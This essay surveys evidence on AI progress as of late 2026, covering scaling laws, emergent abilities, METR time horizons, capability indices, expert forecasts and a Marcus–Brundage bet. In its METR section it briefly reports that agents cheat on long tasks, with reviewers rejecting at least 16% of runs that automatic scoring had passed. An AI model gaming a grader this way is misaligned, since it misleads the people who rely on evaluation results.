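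In November, several Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

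Both findings can be true because a crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary miles. A driver that never gets tired or drunk can do very well on that average and still misread a scene that almost any adult would understand. When one person misjudges a closure, the next driver probably won't, but cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. The mileage is strong evidence that machines can match people at routine driving in the places Waymo serves. A few incidents at closures can be better evidence of how machines cope with changed conditions than another million uneventful miles.

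### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect this gap, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check results easily and without mistakes. Lean does this for proofs, but no program does it for decisions about which question is worth a year's work.

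In the Unique Games paper, the model produced an argument that passes a computer check, but an expert in the field found its exposition nearly unreadable, and its citations were often irrelevant. A checker can reject a false step, but it doesn't test whether anyone can follow the argument.

Other evidence fits the distinction less well. In OpenAI's figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though engineers can test code by running it. Epoch's task was verifiable too, since a training method either improves a network or doesn't, but feedback was expensive because testing each guess required an experiment. The important difference may be how much a system can learn per dollar spent on attempts, rather than whether there is a correct answer to check against.

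It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. Success on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months, so the less checkable work is improving as well. Nobody has a common scale for comparing that improvement with the step from the unit-distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis. Progress is also easier to see where a computer can certify it, which would make the gap seem to widen even if it didn't. To measure the gap, researchers could pick pairs of tasks that take skilled people equally long, one with an automatic check and one without, and have experts grade the unchecked work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the gap was growing.

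Whether training on checkable problems also improves models at open-ended work matters a good deal for the current-methods claim, because people become competent at such work with very poor feedback. A new manager may wait two years to find out whether a hiring decision was right, and never learn how the other candidate would have done. If models improve at open-ended work only when somebody builds a checker for it, they will fall short of biological-level intelligence in most of what people do, even if they settle many conjectures. Training on checkable problems seems to have already improved their performance on other work to some extent. If that continues, the shortage of checkers would slow their progress but not stop it.

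## Trends over time and the question of a threshold

Researchers have to measure successive systems in the same way to learn how fast machines are improving and whether that improvement is about to stop. A single result, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can't show either. The most regular trend researchers have found is in how well language models predict text.

### Scaling laws

A model's prediction error is called its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the word-piece that comes next, and its loss at that point is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

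In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the average falls along a smooth curve called a power law as models, data and computation grow, so that each tenfold increase cuts it by about the same proportion. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of word-pieces in the training text. The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion word-pieces. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as many word-pieces would take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to 1.81. The model's typical probability for the right word-piece (a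 geometric average) would rise from about 14% to 16%.

Those numbers don't show what else the larger model could do. Loss is an average over everything in the text, including spelling, names and clichés. If one word-piece in 10,000 were the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gave to the right answer rose from 10% to nearly 100%, its average loss would fall by only about 0.0002. The model would have learned to add, but the drop would be too small to notice on a graph.

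### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, that intelligence needs only simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. If so, abilities that researchers expected to require special designs would appear in plain networks once the networks were big enough.

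Branwen's explanation is that networks learn shortcuts first, such as memorizing particular sums, because those are the quickest to learn. But a large collection of text contains so many sums that memorizing them all takes more room than a general procedure for addition, so training then favors the procedure. The main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design, yet could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion weights, but they had not done so at GPT-3's 175 billion.

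Branwen acknowledges a gap in the essay's argument, since the loss curves gave no way to predict which abilities would appear next, or when.

Critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun mostly accept the curves but deny that they lead to general intelligence. A model with a lower loss predicts text better but may still lack whatever text leaves out. Halving the two terms of the loss that can shrink also takes about 8 times the weights and 12 times the text, or some 90 times the computation, according to Hoffmann's formula, and by LeCun's count developers already use nearly all public text. Some early believers in scaling have also changed their emphasis. Ilya Sutskever, who championed scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was going back to an age of research.

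Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, not just from building a bigger GPT-3. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can answer that reinforcement learning is another simple algorithm that improves with scale. That may be true, but the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if any method that works at scale counts in its favor. The 2020 version was easier to refute, and it held up better than most researchers expected. The current-methods claim covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so this progress supports it whichever one was responsible.

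### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did much better at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If general intelligence emerged this way, a modest increase in scale could greatly improve a mediocre system, and nobody could predict the improvement from earlier trends.

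Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the whole task is

$$0.80^{10}\approx 11\%\qquad 0.95^{10}\approx 60\%\qquad 0.99^{10}\approx 90\%$$

If a task takes several steps and is scored all-or-nothing, a model that gradually improves at the steps will seem to acquire the task suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for answers with some of the digits right, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities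 suddenly by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

Success on the whole task still matters in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The steps are also rarely independent. If a model that gets each step right 80% of the time learned to catch and fix half of its mistakes, it would get each step right 90% of the time and complete a ten-step task 35% of the time instead of 11%. Learning to check its work could therefore steeply raise a model's success rate on many long tasks at once.

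Later studies found some jumps that the scoring doesn't explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on several tests until their loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different random starting weights. On some tasks the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, and making the networks larger raised the share that learned it. A company that trains only one model at each size would see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on the random starting weights.

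A sudden change in behavior can also have a gradual cause. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It memorized its training examples but failed on new ones for a long time, then quickly became almost perfect on new ones too. The researchers examined its weights and found that the general method had been forming well before the test score rose.

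Predicting such changes is still difficult. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task lets smaller models acquire the ability. They used this to predict when models without the extra training would acquire it, up to about four times the computation of the models they had tested. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year.

Some skills have thresholds in the way that water has a freezing point. A threshold in general ability would require many skills to change together, and no study has found that happening. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply in 2026, but the benchmark's scoring rule could make gradual improvement look steep.

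### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a measure that avoids fixed scores. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually take the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. They then run AI agents on the same tasks and fit a curve,

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

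where t is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything an employee does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of someone new to the project, and that the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

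The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

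Recent time-horizon estimates are rough. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the test. Agents also cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes.

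The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out.

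Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. But time horizons then grew from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, doubling about every three and a half months, and all of that growth was beyond the easier range. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, but it is hard to attribute the whole acceleration to the uneven scale.

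The biggest weakness is probably what the tasks leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, which added work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who graded them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

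Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real work. Extending METR's measure with other benchmarks gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The corresponding figure is 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work, which is 133 times shorter, and 9 minutes from Google's, which is 177 times shorter.

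Some of this gap comes from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of the requests at OpenAI were impossible because of a missing file or a muddled instruction, no model could reach 80%, even on short tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so task length evidently explains less of the failure in real work than in METR's tests. Naam is still right that nobody should read the horizon as the length of job an AI can be trusted to do unsupervised.

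### Capability indices

Another way to follow progress is to merge many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, chosen so that the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

fits the known scores as well as possible. Epoch can then compare models that never took the same tests, and the index doesn't run out when models master one benchmark. Its units depend on the formula, though, so whether progress looks straight or curved depends partly on it too.

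A model's overall score can hide its weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six later models on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

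In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own index of progress had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computation and investment. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report differ a good deal in emphasis but do not quite contradict each other.

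EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around METR's overall estimate as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

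The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph to test one of these explanations. dprkay suspects that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued only that a jump alone could not explain the data. The difference between a jump and faster growth matters for prediction, because a one-time gain won't recur on its own, whereas a gain from AI that improves AI might keep growing.

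### From apes to humans

People who expect a threshold often point to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, but only the human lineage has produced mathematics.

The human brain seems to have changed gradually. Fossil skulls show that its volume roughly tripled over about three million years, and Thomas Püschel and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the increase happened gradually within species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue, found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis like this result. However, size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all in the cerebellum.

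Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* compares animals by encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The larger step is from mouse to chimpanzee if measured as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but from chimpanzee to human if measured as a difference (5 versus 2).

Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick argue for a real threshold. They think a small genetic change allowed the brain to nest phrases inside phrases without limit, an ability that an animal either has or lacks. Nobody has identified the mutation. The archaeological record is also hard to explain by brains alone, since people had brains as large as ours for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote.

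In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Human experimenters ran the tests, which probably favored the children, but the result suggests that young humans surpass other apes at learning from others before they do so in most other skills.

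A small advantage in copying can have a huge effect over many generations. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of what the previous one knew and adds c new skills. If r is less than 1, the stock settles at

$$K=\frac{c}{1-r}$$

If a population gains one new skill per generation and keeps 90% of its existing skills, its stock levels off at 10 skills. Keeping 99% raises that to 100, and keeping 99.9% raises it to 1,000. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland made a similar argument with simulations in 2012. A small improvement in retention can therefore greatly expand a culture without any sudden change in brains. Chimpanzees have some of the abilities that cumulative culture requires. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees who had failed for three months to solve a puzzle box could learn the solution from a trained companion.

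I think culture matters most, and scale and language make the copying possible, but the three are hard to separate because each promotes the others.

That ordering rests on the long delay between large brains and farming, and on the children's lead in social learning but not in reasoning about objects. Neither rules out a late genetic change. A language model starts with most of what human culture has written down, so it doesn't have to repeat the slow accumulation of that knowledge. But training on this writing doesn't guarantee the abilities that let people produce it, and the step from apes to humans is no evidence that the next tripling of a network's size will bring a leap in ability.

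Slate Star Codex recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that, because human brains are similar, AI could go from average to genius almost at once. Katja Grace's data on games suggest a slower transition, since chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Progress in mathematics has been much faster. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and sixteen months later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

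### When a trend can be extended

Extending a trend is reasonable if its cause will continue over the period in question. *METR Time Horizons* applies this test to the tenfold yearly growth in task length. It attributes the speed to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable part of all computation. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computation. The company can multiply that amount by 99 while only doubling its total computation, but another tenfold increase would require more than five times the new total. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown so far, although a fit over several years could hide a recent one.

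Past success is another reason to trust a trend, though the trend in horizons has been a better guide to the general direction than to the level a year ahead. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, partly by extending the long-run trend. Within two months, that prediction looked much too low.

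It can't reveal where growth will stop. Many processes follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off at a ceiling K. Its growth rate at level y is

$$r\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

so at a tenth of the ceiling it is growing only 10% more slowly than at the start. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, which is too wide to detect such a small change. A ceiling ten times above today's level would therefore be practically invisible in the data. METR doesn't fit logistic curves for much the same reason, since tiny differences in the early data produce wildly different ceilings.

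Extrapolating an acceleration is even riskier. If one gain takes six months, the next equal gain three, the next a month and a half, and so on, the total never exceeds a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of this general kind from Anthropic's data implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation requires the acceleration to keep compounding, and one period of faster progress, with much of the evidence redacted, is weak evidence that it will.

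Extending a trend from one ability to another requires another assumption. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Task length also does not measure sample efficiency.

A real plateau would mean that new models from several companies stopped improving, even as computation kept growing, on tests with many harder tasks still unsolved. Without those harder tasks, scores level off because models have already solved most of the test. If models stayed below people on judgment for several generations while their programming kept improving, confidence that current methods can reach biological-level intelligence should fall considerably.

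Steady progress can also look like a jump. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company that releases a model every six months will roughly triple its horizon with each release, even if its research advances smoothly. Researchers could look for a real jump by testing saved copies of one model from closely spaced points in its training, with scoring that gives partial credit. If many unrelated skills rose sharply between two neighboring copies and changed little before or after, that would be good evidence of a threshold in general ability.

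## Forecasts, expert surveys and tests agreed in advance

Anyone who uses a trend to predict a date has to judge how long the trend will last and what it leaves out. Researchers have asked thousands of experts for that judgment, and we can now check some of their answers.

### What experts answered

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the survey closest to the current-methods claim. It asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 19% worked for companies.

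The question didn't specify how much refinement a current approach could include. Someone who expected AGI from today's networks plus a better kind of memory could reasonably have answered "unlikely" without rejecting the current-methods claim, which allows for refinement. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the weaknesses that the 24 researchers on the accompanying panel saw, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no human-like memory for events. These reasons are more useful than the percentage because they can be checked against later results. The growth of METR's time horizons since then makes the complaint about planning look dated, while the complaint about continuous learning has held up better.

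AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a larger sample of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in a nearly identical survey a year earlier.

The newest large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. In that survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most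 of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for occupations was 2116, more than 69 years later than the median date for tasks. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Most respondents evidently had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever came to mind when they read the question.

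The survey results also depend on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each set of three and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. For example, if three people expected AGI in 2030, 2050 and 2150, the median would be 2050 but the mean would be 2077.

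LEAP's 2050 is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. To have an overall chance of 50%, the median expert needs a conditional chance of

$$\frac{0.50}{0.80}=62.5\%$$

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057.

For an earlier question, LEAP panelists estimated what share of the panel would later judge that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report mistakenly presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected it after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to disagree, would also have answered 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the "23% chance" in December.

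A definition of AGI can be too strict in some ways and too lax in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecasting site Metaculus uses a definition that includes robotics, where progress is slow, but doesn't require carrying out long projects. A system might therefore be able to do most office jobs without meeting the definition, or meet it without being able to do those jobs.

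### Old predictions

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. These failed predictions are weak evidence about current methods, since Simon's programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. They are better evidence that experts can be far too quick to generalize from a few early successes.

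Skeptics have made the opposite mistake. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but they did it in 19. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. He was wrong, because chess programs later beat everyone without being able to hold a conversation. Their success at chess was therefore not evidence of general intelligence.

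More recent skeptics have also done badly. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reports that Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion the next. Luu had earlier checked well-known futurists' predictions and found most of those wrong too. But Zitron's prediction was about business, and a company can prosper whether or not its technology matches human intelligence.

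### Forecasts of the last 18 months

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table adds the public's forecast from the spring LEAP survey and the company leaders' range reported by Wladawsky-Berger.

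| Group | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| General public | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2037 | 26.7 hours in September 2026, by Naam's extension of METR's measure |
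| Benjamin Todd | 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion, but overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace |
| Company leaders | Human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 | Disputed |

As a rule, Todd expects whatever company leaders promise in six months to arrive in six to 18 months. He blames his own errors partly on the fact that he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one.

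Todd's long list of misses is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the misses are not independent. If AI as a whole progresses faster than people expect, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. Some forecasts were also accurate. Most people correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. For example, forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

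Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". LEAP's experts were divided. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter gave an 81% chance, and the bottom quarter 30%, that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of them, so its solution should raise the odds on the optimists' view of AI, relative to the pessimists', by

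$$\frac{0.81}{0.30}=2.7$$

This is a modest ratio, because the pessimists had allowed for a fair chance of success. The 2054 forecast did much worse.

### Who changed their minds in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is near the early end of current opinion. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Legg had already written in 2011 that human-level AI would probably arrive around 2028.

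In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Legg's 65% forecast is for AI matching typical people and Erdil's 20% is for AI surpassing every expert, so they disagree less than it appears, and someone could consistently accept both forecasts.

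Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that improve training, whether or not anyone can explain them. One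 of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A friend of his who works in AI argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

The analogy is weakest on checking ideas, since checking a proof in Lean takes almost no compute and training experiments take a lot. In Epoch's trial, described earlier, the two models that hadn't seen the human method fell far short of it. Patel also cites direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who sees no such speedup in their own workplace. Patel agrees that today's models can't automate most office jobs, because they learn poorly on the job, but thinks they can still automate AI research.

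The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecast twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would delay its climax to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. The reason for the change was the same METR estimate.

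### Why it helps to agree on the test first

Agreeing on a test in advance prevents believers and skeptics from choosing only the results that support their views. The ARC organizers' failed prediction about how many moves machines would need was informative because it was also made before the results were known.

Suppose two people disagree about whether current methods are close to general intelligence, and they agree on ten tasks before testing a system. Assume the tasks are independent, and that the system has an 80% chance at each if current methods are close and a 50% chance if they aren't. The chance of at least eight successes is then 68% in the first case and 5.5% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 12. If the person who thinks current methods are close instead waits for the results and presents any two successes as proof, the ratio is about 1, because a system with a 50%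 chance at each task succeeds at two or more 99% of the time.

Marcus and Miles Brundage made a real bet of this kind on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that success at eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be 91% confident that AI will succeed to take Brundage's side. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

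The tasks involve no robotics. Developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Until a panel of judges decides, the standings below are estimates based on results described earlier and on what each task requires.

| Task | Where it seems to stand in December 2026 |
|---|---|
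| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Probably close, though knowing when to laugh is hard to score |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Probably close, since a whole novel fits in a prompt |
| Write short obituaries with no invented facts | Uncertain, because one invention is enough to fail |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Partly done: Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store only in 2027 |
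| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably close, since software can look up every citation |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Uncertain: Astra can do week-long software tasks, but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Probably the furthest off, with the screenplays |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | As for the books |
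| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | Arguably done, if the October proofs count as scientific discoveries |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably the closest: Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the test requires 20 papers out of 20 |

If AI fails at the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight other tasks. A system with an independent 90% chance at each would do so only 43% of the time. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if most people would call the system generally intelligent, so a narrow failure would be weak evidence against the current-methods claim. Eight successes would be strong evidence about performance, but they would not show how much data the system had needed.

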